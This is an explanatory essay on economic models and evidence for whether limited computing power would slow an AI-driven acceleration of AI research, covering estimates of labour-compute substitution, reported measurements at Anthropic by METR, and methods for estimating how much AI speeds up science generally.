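The economic estimates also describe the effect of having more workers, whereas AI systems doing research could become smarter and faster as well. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how fast progress would be if everyone in a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. The group was small, but its guesses concern researchers' ability, which a count of workers leaves out.

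Finally, Davidson questions the comparison of AI research to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. A company could improve its AI by extrapolating from small runs, designing better experiments, writing better *scaffolding* (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps), or having models generate their own training data. Each route has its own ρ, and the company needs only one that works, so the objection succeeds only if a shortage of computing power blocks them all.

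Davidson thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible and a ceiling below 30 somewhat so, and therefore places ρ between −0.2 and 0. This rests on conversations with AI researchers and on thinking through what they could do with unlimited labour, not on measurement. The choice within that range matters little at first and a lot later on. With equal weights, ten times the labour raises the pace 2.8-fold at ρ = −0.2 and 3.2-fold at ρ = 0, but with 100,000 times the labour the figures are 20 and 316. Davidson concludes that computing power probably wouldn't stop an explosion in its early stages but might well do so later. The note puts the chance of at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without extra hardware, at 10% to 40%. (*Effective* compute counts better algorithms as if they were more chips.)

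### The symmetry objection

A comment under the note raises a different objection to the formula. The CES function treats labour and computing power alike, so if unlimited labour can raise the pace of research only sixfold, the same must be true of unlimited computing power. By that reasoning, if today's AI companies had all their staff but only an abacus to compute with, modern chips could make their research at most six times as fast, which is absurd.

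The history of the field raises the same difficulty as the abacus example. According to the comment, the computing power available for experiments has grown roughly 100-million-fold since AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the current boom in 2012, while research labour has grown 1,000- to 10,000-fold. Computing power per researcher has therefore risen perhaps 100,000-fold. At ρ = −0.4, a rise of that size cuts the value of an extra 1% of computing power, relative to an extra 1% of labour, to a hundredth of what it was. Companies should then be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips, but the share seems to be growing.

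Davidson found this argument convincing against the simple formula, but less so against one based on the number of near-frontier experiments. That number has not risen sharply and may have fallen slightly, while research labour has grown perhaps tenfold, after allowing for duplicated effort and less able recruits. With a tenfold change in the ratio of labour to experiments, ρ = −0.4 gives sensible results, in which additional labour helps less than it used to but still helps.

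However, this defence weakens one of Davidson's own replies. At ρ = −0.4, multiplying labour by ten while the number of near-frontier experiments stays fixed makes research about 2.4 times as fast. Steady progress over the past decade is therefore roughly what a sceptic would expect too, so it doesn't show that near-frontier experiments are unimportant.

The comment also describes a company with the same chips as OpenAI, whose researchers think ten times more slowly and are, at best, as good as OpenAI's median employee. If this company would make progress about ten times more slowly than OpenAI, then one with much better and faster researchers should make progress much faster. It would be a strange coincidence if the gains from better researchers ran out at exactly the human level. A sceptic can reply that the slow company would have more chips than it could use, whereas real researchers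 keep asking for more. But Davidson admits that extra chips would help even slow researchers, who could let a program search through thousands of designs, and calls this probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version.

A sceptic could accept a low ceiling on the speed-up. Or they could treat labour and computing power differently, and hold that more computing power always helps, while labour multiplies the result only up to a limit, because at some point nobody can design a better experiment and nothing can be learned from smaller ones. The comment calls such a model somewhat plausible. A sceptic could also point to serial time, since a million extra researchers can't fit more rounds of experiments into a month.

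Research taste, the knowledge of which experiments are worth running, may need computing power too. According to another comment, this knowledge goes out of date as the field advances, so AI researchers would have to keep running frontier experiments to maintain it. Davidson replies that copies of an AI system can pool their experience, so if an advance takes 1,000 experiments, the AI learns from all of them, while a human expert may see ten up close.

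### What the prices of staff and chips reveal

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to replace the borrowed estimate with one from AI companies. Their paper, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, uses the fact that a company that minimises its costs will shift towards whichever input has become relatively cheap, and will shift further if the two inputs are easy to exchange. This gives the equation

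ln(compute per researcher) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant

If wages double relative to the price of compute, σ is 0 for a company that leaves its compute per researcher unchanged, 1 for one that doubles it, and 2 for one that quadruples it. Whitfill and Wu collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and estimates of training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

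With raw computing power as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2.58, well above 1. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies bought so many more that chips took up a rising share of their spending. Labour and computing power therefore look like good substitutes. With near-frontier experiments as the input, the estimate is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

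An invented company shows how the same history can produce both answers.

| | At the start | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | 1 | 2 |
| Price of a unit of compute | 1 | 0.1 |
| Compute per researcher | 1 | 100 |
| Size of a near-frontier experiment | 1 | 100 |
| Price of a near-frontier experiment | 1 | 10 |
| Near-frontier experiments per researcher | 1 | 1 |

Labour has become 20 times as expensive relative to compute, and the company uses 100 times as much compute per researcher, so σ between labour and compute is about 1.5. But a near-frontier experiment now costs ten times as much, because the compute it needs has grown faster than the price of compute has fallen. Labour has therefore become five times cheaper relative to experiments. If the company could easily replace experiments with labour, it would now run fewer experiments per researcher. It runs just as many as before,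 so σ between labour and experiments is 0.

The right answer depends on whether researchers need experiments that grow with the largest models, and price data can't show whether they do. The second estimate also assumes that nobody gets better at extrapolating from small runs to large ones, though Davidson expects this improvement to be one of the main things abundant labour achieves.

The data are also weaker for the second estimate. Companies don't publish how much computing they use for experiments, so Whitfill and Wu set it at one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which leaves the regression with almost no variation for estimating how companies respond when that number changes. The one-third ratio is uncertain, since Epoch AI later estimated that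 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error that stayed constant over the decade would not harm the estimate, but Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

According to Whitfill and Wu, if σ is below 1, an explosion can happen only if each improvement in algorithms makes the next so much easier to find that human researchers alone would eventually set one off. They consider this fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion is at least possible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven co-authors, describes the earlier findings as inconclusive. It suggests giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how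 much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Five researchers and 900 times the labour

In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). It asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would provide 900 times as much cognitive labour. Experimental compute would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have enough extra chips to run the copies.

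The researchers estimated that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast, and stressed how unsure they were. Most said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so more labour wouldn't make an enormous difference.

In the CES function with equal weights, 900 times the labour doubles the pace if ρ is about −1 and raises it 20-fold if ρ is about −0.07. The interviews therefore cover nearly the whole range in dispute, from a severe bottleneck to almost none.

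The researchers reasoned that abundant labour would greatly increase the number of small experiments, which are limited by the time it takes to write code. How much this helps depends on whether the results carry over to large models, which they sometimes don't. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-2. Large runs would gain less from better code, because companies already remove most bugs at a small scale.

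They disagreed about how much researchers could gain by choosing experiments better. One thought that many people are already good at this, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could be. Another suspected that a few experiments account for most of the value, so a company that ran more of the best ones could gain a lot. Others pointed to work that uses little computing power, such as writing prompts and scaffolding, or adapting a finished model to a special task. One suggested getting around the shortage of computing power by having AI systems earn money to buy chips.

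Forethought found the five researchers through its authors' professional networks, and says they best represent those who expect fairly rapid progress. They also had to imagine AI labour that didn't yet exist. By 2026, economists could at least check their models against companies that were using AI labour.

### How much help the next model has to give

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in human labour or computing power. Their answer depends on a loop with three links. The acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of the three links multiply to more than 1.

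The paper assumes that algorithmic efficiency and total research effort have both tripled each year, which implies that doubling research effort doubles efficiency. Doubling efficiency in turn adds about 4.5 points to an AI system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For the cycle to repeat, those 4.5 points must double research effort again, so each point must raise it by roughly 15%.

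To estimate the actual figure roughly, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that the older model didn't make engineers more productive, and uses a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. A rate of 15% per point would have required about a ninefold gain.

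The true figure for that period was probably lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it covers only people's work, while research effort also includes experiments. An input's effect depends on its share of spending, as in Benjamin F. Jones's model. If salaries make up a third of the cost, as one estimate for training large models suggests, a 9% rise in staff productivity would raise research effort by only about 3%. But the value of each point seems to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The figure for the latest models could therefore be much higher than the average over 16 points.

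In this model, if AI labour and experimental compute are strong complements, each further increase in AI labour adds less to research effort, and the feedback loop weakens as it runs. AI systems that do research also run on chips that a company could use for experiments instead. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. A company would presumably make such a shift only if it valued the extra AI labour more than the experiments it gave up.

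Some better algorithms also help only in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work the paper discusses, estimate that algorithmic progress has been about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, where an algorithm can't help until the training run is big enough, AI researchers could invent ever better algorithms and still have to wait for hardware before the models improved. Running experiments more cleverly would not remove that limit, because it applies to the final training run.

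### More tasks and cheaper labour

A second model, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), separates two kinds of progress that the first one combines. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. In this model, an intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other.

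If AI can do half of all research tasks, even unlimited AI labour makes research only about 6 times as fast under the elasticity between tasks that Tadepalli uses (σ = 0.61), because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90%, the limit rises to about 370 times. But a company whose chips supply only nine times as much labour as its human staff has ten times the labour of the staff alone, so its research can go at most ten times as fast. When AI learns new tasks, the company has the same number of AI workers to spread across more tasks.

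Tadepalli measures AI efficiency mainly by how quickly the computing power needed for a given score on a set of science questions has fallen. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year while research staff grow about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. If that figure were below 2, the acceleration would die out.

Capability is harder to observe, because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli infers it from the length of software tasks that AI can complete. METR has found that this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Comparing it with the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests suggests that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. On this estimate, capability passes its own threshold by a factor of 3.45.

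All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew them at random 200,000 times from the ranges in the literature. Progress accelerated without limit in 49% of the draws. Insufficient efficiency alone prevented this in 37%, insufficient capability alone in 7%, and both in 7%. Progress accelerated without limit in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest growth in efficiency, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as a probability. The figure depends on the ranges, and estimates of the most important input differ tenfold between sources.

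This model leaves out experimental compute, which is the most important fact about it for the dispute about computing power. It includes chips only as a way to run AI researchers. If those researchers also need a fixed stock of chips for experiments, and σ between researchers and these chips is below 1, their research has a ceiling however efficient and capable they become, and many of the simulated explosions would stop there. The 49% figure therefore rests on the assumption that the objection from experiments fails. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model is also biased in the other direction, because it treats AI that chooses research directions better than any human as merely more efficient labour.

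### What Anthropic and METR reported

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, figures Anthropic published in September 2026 show that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time, and none worked fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

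These figures describe how much labour AI supplies, and converting them into a pace of progress requires an assumption about how well one input can replace another. This is difficult even within a researcher's own work. Anthropic's engineers were producing about eight times as much code in mid-2026 as in 2024, and METR (2026) showed that this increase could have very different explanations. Coding might have become at least 23 times as fast, with researchers spending most of the time they saved on other work that code can't replace. Or the speedup might have been much smaller, with each extra piece of code being more valuable.

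Estimates of what it would take to double overall progress differed just as widely. In April, Anthropic had estimated that it would take about ten times the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported, or roughly a fortyfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed this and guessed that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough. It read a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project as implying about eight times.

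METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed roughly 80% of it to AI, though with much uncertainty. It also cautioned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

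A doubling of the pace fits Redwood Research's guess better than Anthropic's earlier one, but we can infer little about ρ from it because nobody knows how much labour AI was adding. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. If the true figure is 12, a doubling implies ρ of about −0.8 in the CES function with equal weights. More labour alone could then raise the pace to at most 2.4 times the old one, and Anthropic would already be close to that ceiling. If the figure is 4, a doubling implies ρ = 0 and no ceiling. Both calculations ignore the growth of Anthropic's computing power, which also contributed to progress. Further measurements could distinguish the two cases, since a rise to four times the old pace without faster growth in computing power would rule out a ceiling of 2.4.

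In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR looked for bottlenecks directly and saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. METR said it wasn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of these limits had changed several times during the assessment. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because, according to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

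On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models. Zinner adds that, according to a document from the day before, Anthropic's newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

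## Methods for estimating how much AI could speed up a field

To estimate how much AI speeds up a field, researchers compare its pace with AI to its pace without it, but they can observe only one of these at a time. Anthropic's staff guessed the unobserved pace, and METR estimated it from the company's earlier progress. People who study other fields mostly use one of five methods, which treat the replacement of scarce inputs very differently.

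| Method | What it measures | How it treats substitution | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a project into tasks | The share of today's work that AI could do | Leaves it out, unless someone adds it by hand | Keeps every step of the old project |
| Fitting a production function to past inputs | How output or spending changed with the mix of inputs | Assumes one constant elasticity | Extends a small change in the mix to a huge one |
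| Asking experts about imagined extra inputs | What researchers believe | Includes whatever the experts think of | Few experts, and none has seen the situation |
| Randomized trials | What today's AI does for one person's output | Includes what people manage during the trial | Short trials, easily counted outcomes, outdated AI |
| Studying past shocks that made one input cheap | The effect on a whole field over years | Includes new methods and reorganisation | Other things changed too, and the shock was narrow |

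### Breaking a project into tasks

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* goes through 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists. Epoch AI judged that 6 of them, such as writing grant applications, need only abstract reasoning. If all 14 took the same amount of time, doing those 6 instantly would make the work at most 1.75 times as fast. Epoch AI judged that planning and directing studies needs more than abstract reasoning, but reclassifying that one task would raise the limit to 2.

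Gao and Wang (2023), in *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research*, automated this kind of comparison for 292 fields. They collected verb-noun pairs, such as "learn representation", from the titles of AI papers and patents to represent what AI can do. They then measured how often the same pairs appear in the titles of each field's papers. Fields with a large overlap also tended to be the ones already using AI (correlation 0.89). The method ranks fields but doesn't estimate speed-ups, and its data end in 2019. It also misses work that never appears in a title, such as waiting three weeks for cells to grow.

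To estimate a speed-up from tasks, we need to know how long each kind of work takes. Suppose the average project in some field takes 100 weeks, with 40 spent on thinking, 30 on bench work and 30 on waiting. These steps happen one after another. Each row of the table adds a change to the row above.

| | Thinking | Bench work | Waiting | Total weeks | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 | – |
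| Thinking becomes instant | 0 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 1.7 |
| The project needs half as many experiments | 0 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 3.3 |
| Bench work becomes three times as fast | 0 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 5 |

Waiting now takes up three-quarters of the remaining time, so even instant bench work would raise the speed-up only to 6.7.

If thinking were instant and bench work faster, but the number of experiments stayed the same, the project would take 40 weeks, a speed-up of 2.5. The Vienna team made its estimate for biomedicine this way, holding the number of experiments fixed. Any reduction in that number multiplies the speed-up. A sixfold reduction, the median in the review of automated laboratories, would raise it to 15, while the 1.3-fold reduction from the few comparisons that involve human choice would raise it to only 3.25. The estimate for this field therefore depends more on how far AI can reduce the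 number of experiments, which hardly anyone has measured, than on how fast AI thinks.

The speed-up also depends on how the laboratory organises its work. If it already runs all its experiments at the same time, halving the number of experiments reduces bench work but not waiting time, and the speed-up in the last row falls from 5 to 2.9. Choosing experiments well may also take extra thinking. If the project needs ten times as much thinking as today, and AI thinks 100 times as fast as people, the project takes four weeks longer and the speed-up falls from 5 to 4.2.

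### What past data and expert guesses can settle

An economist can fit a production function by collecting figures on past inputs and output and looking for the parameters that reproduce them. This doesn't require a list of tasks. Benjamin F. Jones's ρ of −1 comes from a study of scientific teams that used this method, and Whitfill and Wu did something similar with AI companies' spending. The method is limited by the narrow range of past data, and quite different parameters may fit the same history.

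A common model of the whole economy's research is a good example. It says that

growth of technology = constant × (research effort)^λ × (level of technology)^(−β)

The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, which economists call *stepping on toes*. A positive β means that progress gets harder as technology advances, which they call *fishing out*. Bloom and colleagues estimated that research effort grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2015, while technology improved at a fairly steady rate. In this model, steady growth is enough to estimate only the ratio of λ to β, so a λ of 1 with a β of 3.1 fits the history about as well as a λ of 0.75 with a β of 2.4. But if research effort suddenly rose a hundredfold, progress would at first be 100 times as fast under the first pair of values and only 32 times as fast under the second.

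Experts can take into account changes that have never happened and so don't appear in past data, but their answers can fit very different models. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who guessed that the programme would go about five times as fast with ten times the computing power. If labour and computing power combine through the CES function, with weights that add up to 1, then at ρ = 0 the guess implies a weight of 0.7 on computing power, and 900 times the labour would make progress about 8 times as fast. At ρ = −0.4, the same guess implies a weight of 0.79, and 900 times the labour would make progress only 1.7 times as fast.

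Forethought asked its five interviewees about a 900-fold increase in labour. An interviewer could learn more by asking each expert about twofold, tenfold and hundredfold increases in each input. The interviewer could then infer what ρ the expert has in mind from how their answers level off, though this wouldn't show whether the expert is right.

### Randomized trials of researchers with AI

Trials measure AI's effect instead of relying on what people believe about it, but they measure a much narrower outcome. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 31,020 preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before or without peer review. In the summer of 2024, the researchers who had posted a random half of these papers received comments on them written by a language model. Over the next month, these papers had 12.55% more revisions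 than the others. Few people revise a preprint in any given month, so this amounts to 0.005 extra revisions per paper, or about 80 extra revisions from more than 15,000 sets of comments.

The AI comments stood in for criticism from knowledgeable colleagues, which is scarce. Revisions rose by about 20% among authors outside English-speaking countries and by 19% among early-career authors. Among authors better placed to get such criticism, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. That pattern fits substitution, although a clear effect in one group and an unclear one in another don't prove that the groups differ. The control group received no email, so some authors may have responded to the reminder rather than the comments. On the other hand, many recipients probably never read the comments, which came from early-2024 AI, so people who choose to use current AI could gain far more.

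Trials with programmers come closer to measuring the pace of work. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) reviews the main ones. In three experiments with 4,867 professional developers, an AI assistant raised the number of completed tasks by about 26%. In another trial, experienced developers working on software they knew well were about 19% slower with early-2025 AI. When the same team tried again in 2026, newer AI seemed to speed developers up, but the team couldn't reliably measure by how much. Selection was one reason, because if developers refuse to give up AI for the tasks where it helps most, those tasks never enter the experiment and the measured benefit is too small.

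The conclusion drawn from a single trial can depend on which outcome is measured. In an experiment with 69 students, researchers and developers, AI more than doubled how much of a task the median participant completed, but the median score on questions about the resulting code fell from 100% to 87.5%. In Active Site's laboratory trial, novices with AI showed no advantage in completing the whole workflow, but Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that they did better on 16 of 17 steps.

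Nobody has run a convincing trial of AI's effect on the number of discoveries. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) reported that when a large company gave an AI tool to more than 1,000 materials scientists in random order, those with the tool discovered 44% more materials. In May 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the paper's author had been a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the data or the results.

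A real trial of this kind would have to be very large. If 5% of researchers made an important discovery within three years, and AI raised this to 6%, each group would need about 8,000 researchers by the usual rule for trial size. Even much smaller trials take so long that the AI changes before they finish. One trial with doctoral students and junior economists, described in the AEA RCT Registry's *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being* (2026), is planned to run from February 2026 to June 2028.

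A trial can also overstate what a whole field would gain. Suppose ten biologists share one microscope and five of them receive AI. Those five finish their analyses early, book more hours at the microscope and publish more, partly at the expense of the other five. If all ten had AI, they could not all book more hours, because they would still share one microscope.

### When one input suddenly becomes cheap

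When the price of an input changes for everyone, researchers compete for the same microscopes, invent new methods and reorganise their laboratories, all of which affects the outcome. However, it is hard to find a similar comparison group for whom the price did not change.

The race to sequence the human genome provided a natural experiment. The company Celera charged for its data on certain genes until the public project had sequenced them too, about two years later at most. Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, found that those genes led to 20% to 30% less research and product development than genes that had been in the public domain from the start. Equivalently, free data led to 25% to 43% more. The study compares many genes over the same years, which rules out most other explanations, but removing a fee is a far smaller change than a thousandfold increase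 in thinking.

AlphaFold made a much bigger change. In 2025, the Innovation Growth Lab reported that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental protein structures. A cheap prediction might have replaced the measurement, but these researchers measured more than before, so for them the two were complements. (Laboratories that were about to do well may also have been quicker to adopt it.)

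The estimated speed-up from AlphaFold depends heavily on which outcome is considered. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to determine as many structures as AlphaFold predicted in one year. Benjamin F. Jones argues that AlphaFold has not accelerated drug design as a whole very much. The estimated speed-up is therefore 80 for predicted structures, about 1.4 for measured structures and close to 1 for drugs.

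Mathematics in 2026 is the clearest recent case, because thinking suddenly became abundant and mathematicians could measure the effect against an existing list of open problems. Most sciences have no such list. Epoch AI points out that specialised software has automated much of the programming in research, with rather marginal benefits. This is weak evidence about bottlenecks unless we can estimate how fast research would have gone without the software.

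### From benchmarks to a field estimate

Jones proposes a way to combine measurement with a breakdown into tasks, using the benchmarks on which AI developers test their models. It starts from a stated outcome and a list of the tasks that lead to it. For each task, a benchmark supplies

c = correct results per dollar from AI / correct results per dollar from people

AI takes over the tasks where c is at least 1, and g in Jones's model is the share of all tasks that these make up. To estimate ρ, the remaining parameter, experimenters would vary how much AI, human labour or computing power goes into each task and see how the final outcome changes.

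At ρ = −1, if all tasks have equal weight and people could do them all, the model reduces to

speed-up = 1 / (average of 1/√c)²

where c counts as 1 for tasks that people keep. Suppose replicating a published study takes four tasks, with these invented values:

| Task | c |
|---|---|
| Understand the method | 100 |
| Write the code | 25 |
| Run the experiments and fix errors | 4 |
| Judge whether the results support the claim | 0.5 (people keep it) |

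The values of 1/√c are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, which average 0.45, so each dollar buys 4.9 times as many replications as before. If AI learned to understand methods at no cost, this multiple would rise only to 5.5. If it instead became four times as cost-effective as people at judging results, the multiple would rise to 9.5. A developer who wants to speed up research should therefore work on the weakest task, even though improving the strongest one might raise an average score more.

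Jones's example is PaperBench, which asks AI agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers and divides the work into 8,316 separately gradable tasks. When Jones wrote in 2025, the best AI system scored 21%, while machine-learning PhDs who tried three of the papers reached 41% in 48 hours. Qwen, the AI group of the Chinese company Alibaba, has since listed much higher scores, with 93.0% for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. These may not be comparable with the earlier scores, because PaperBench also has a lighter version that grades the code without running it. One early model scored 13% on the full version and 43% on the lighter one.

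The estimated speed-up can be far too high if a score for replicating papers is used as the share of research tasks that AI can do. If AI did 21% of all research tasks at no cost and people did the rest, the speed-up at ρ = −1 would be 1.6. At 93%, it would be about 200. Machine-learning research has not sped up that much, and METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. A score of 93% includes credit for partly finished work, so it is not the share of tasks that AI can do reliably. More importantly, a researcher who replicates a paper already knows which idea to test and that it works. The calculation also leaves out the supply of chips for large experiments, which may be the real bottleneck.

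In other sciences, AI is much further from replicating papers. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), from UniPat AI, contains 93 replication tasks in fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. The experiments are all computer simulations, but the agents have to use each field's specialist software and choose realistic settings. The best of ten AI systems earned an average of 59% of the available credit and fully replicated 14% of the studies. For 71 of the 93 studies, no system managed a full replication. The agents often built and ran a model successfully, then failed to show that its results supported the study's claim.

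The gap between 59% and 14% shows why the choice of ρ matters. Averaging partial credit corresponds to ρ = 1 and treats partial progress as a proportional share of a result. If one wrong setting makes a study worthless, only the 14% figure is relevant.

Benchmark scores also depend on which papers are in the test and what software surrounds the model. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that every agent it tested did worse on more recent papers. It suggests this is because models have read less about them in training and because newer studies use more computing power. Results on older papers could therefore exaggerate how well AI would do at the frontier of research. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that a change of software can remove a reported limit without a new model. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce a paper's results from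 its own code and data, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025. *CORE-Bench Hard* reports that this model did far better in a different agent program than in the one the organisers had used, and that they now consider the benchmark solved.

### A century of progress in a decade

Estimates for all of science require even more assumptions. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will more likely than not bring a century's worth of technological progress within a decade, starting soon after AI matches human researchers. To allow for physical limits, they give cognitive labour a weight of 0.7 in research effort and physical labour and equipment a weight of 0.3. They combine the two at ρ = 0, which sets no ceiling on how much additional cognitive labour alone can speed up research.

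The table shows what happens at other values of ρ if cognitive labour rises a thousandfold at once and stays there, while the physical inputs don't grow. It converts research effort into progress using MacAskill and Moorhouse's values for stepping on toes (λ = 0.75) and fishing out (β = 2.4). An ordinary year is one in which technology improves by 1.25%, as in their calculation.

| ρ | Research effort | Pace of progress at first | Ordinary years of progress in ten years |
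|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126 times | 38 times | 84 |
| −0.2 | 41 times | 16 times | 59 |
| −0.4 | 14 times | 7 times | 39 |
| −1 | 3.3 times | 2.5 times | 18 |

Research effort differs by a factor of 38 between the top and bottom rows, but progress over ten years differs by a factor of less than 5. Duplication narrows the gap a little, though most of the narrowing comes from fishing out, because a field that moves faster reaches the harder problems sooner.

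MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI research effort to grow far more than a thousandfold. In their conservative scenario, it grows fivefold a year for a decade, or about ten-million-fold in total. They calculate that this would produce more than 300 years of progress if AI research effort could replace every other input. But a low ρ limits how much progress any amount of labour can produce. By the table's method, even unlimited cognitive labour from the first day would give about 112 years of progress in the decade at ρ = −0.2, 45 at ρ = −0.4 and 18 at ρ = −1. With fixed physical inputs, a century of progress in a decade therefore requires a ρ of about −0.2 or higher. Nobody has measured ρ for science as a whole precisely enough to tell whether it is that high.

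The estimate also depends on the weight of 0.7, which comes from labour's share of American R&D spending. Some of that labour is handling mice and equipment. If only half of the labour is thinking, the weight is 0.35, and a thousandfold increase in thinking at ρ = 0 multiplies research effort by 11 instead of 126. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could also do some of the work now counted as non-labour spending.

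They give several arguments against a low ceiling. With research labour so abundant, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of it to designing the best experiments and analysing the results. AI researchers could reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Society would also invest in more experiments, first by employing people under AI direction and later by using robots. This last argument is the strongest, because it removes the assumption that physical inputs are fixed. If physical inputs grew tenfold, research effort at ρ = −1 would rise from 3.3 to 33 times today's level, and the decade would bring 54 years of progress instead of 18. The timing of this growth is less certain, since somebody has to build the laboratories and robots before the decade ends.

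MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that total progress is an average over fields, so mathematics and computer science could provide a century's worth of progress even if medicine made none. Jones disagrees, arguing that the slowest fields hold back the economy, but thinks that far smaller gains would still matter a great deal. If AI raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's, instead of about 15 times.

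### Whether more papers mean more progress

Technology in these models is a single number that always rises with research effort. In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that link. They point out that the number of papers published per year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress by any available measure was constant or slowing. When researchers compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, they rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, even though science had gained far more money and people. The share of Nobel-winning work less than 20 years old fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that all these measures have flaws. For example, one that uses citations to identify disruptive papers does not count AlphaFold as disruptive.

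Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the bottleneck is scientists' attention, and they compare the drive for more output to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, of which 10 are important, and each scientist has time to read 100. A scientist who picks at random reads one important paper a year on average. If AI raises output to 3,000 papers, of which 20 are important, the same scientist reads only two important papers every three years. The field has twice as many important results, but they spread more slowly. In practice, scientists cope by reading papers that others already cite, which makes it even harder for a new idea to get noticed.

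They also expect AI to add errors and to keep bad theories in use for longer. Even before generative AI, mistakes in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. A model can also predict well without being right. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe kept their predictions accurate for centuries by adding small circles to the planets' paths.

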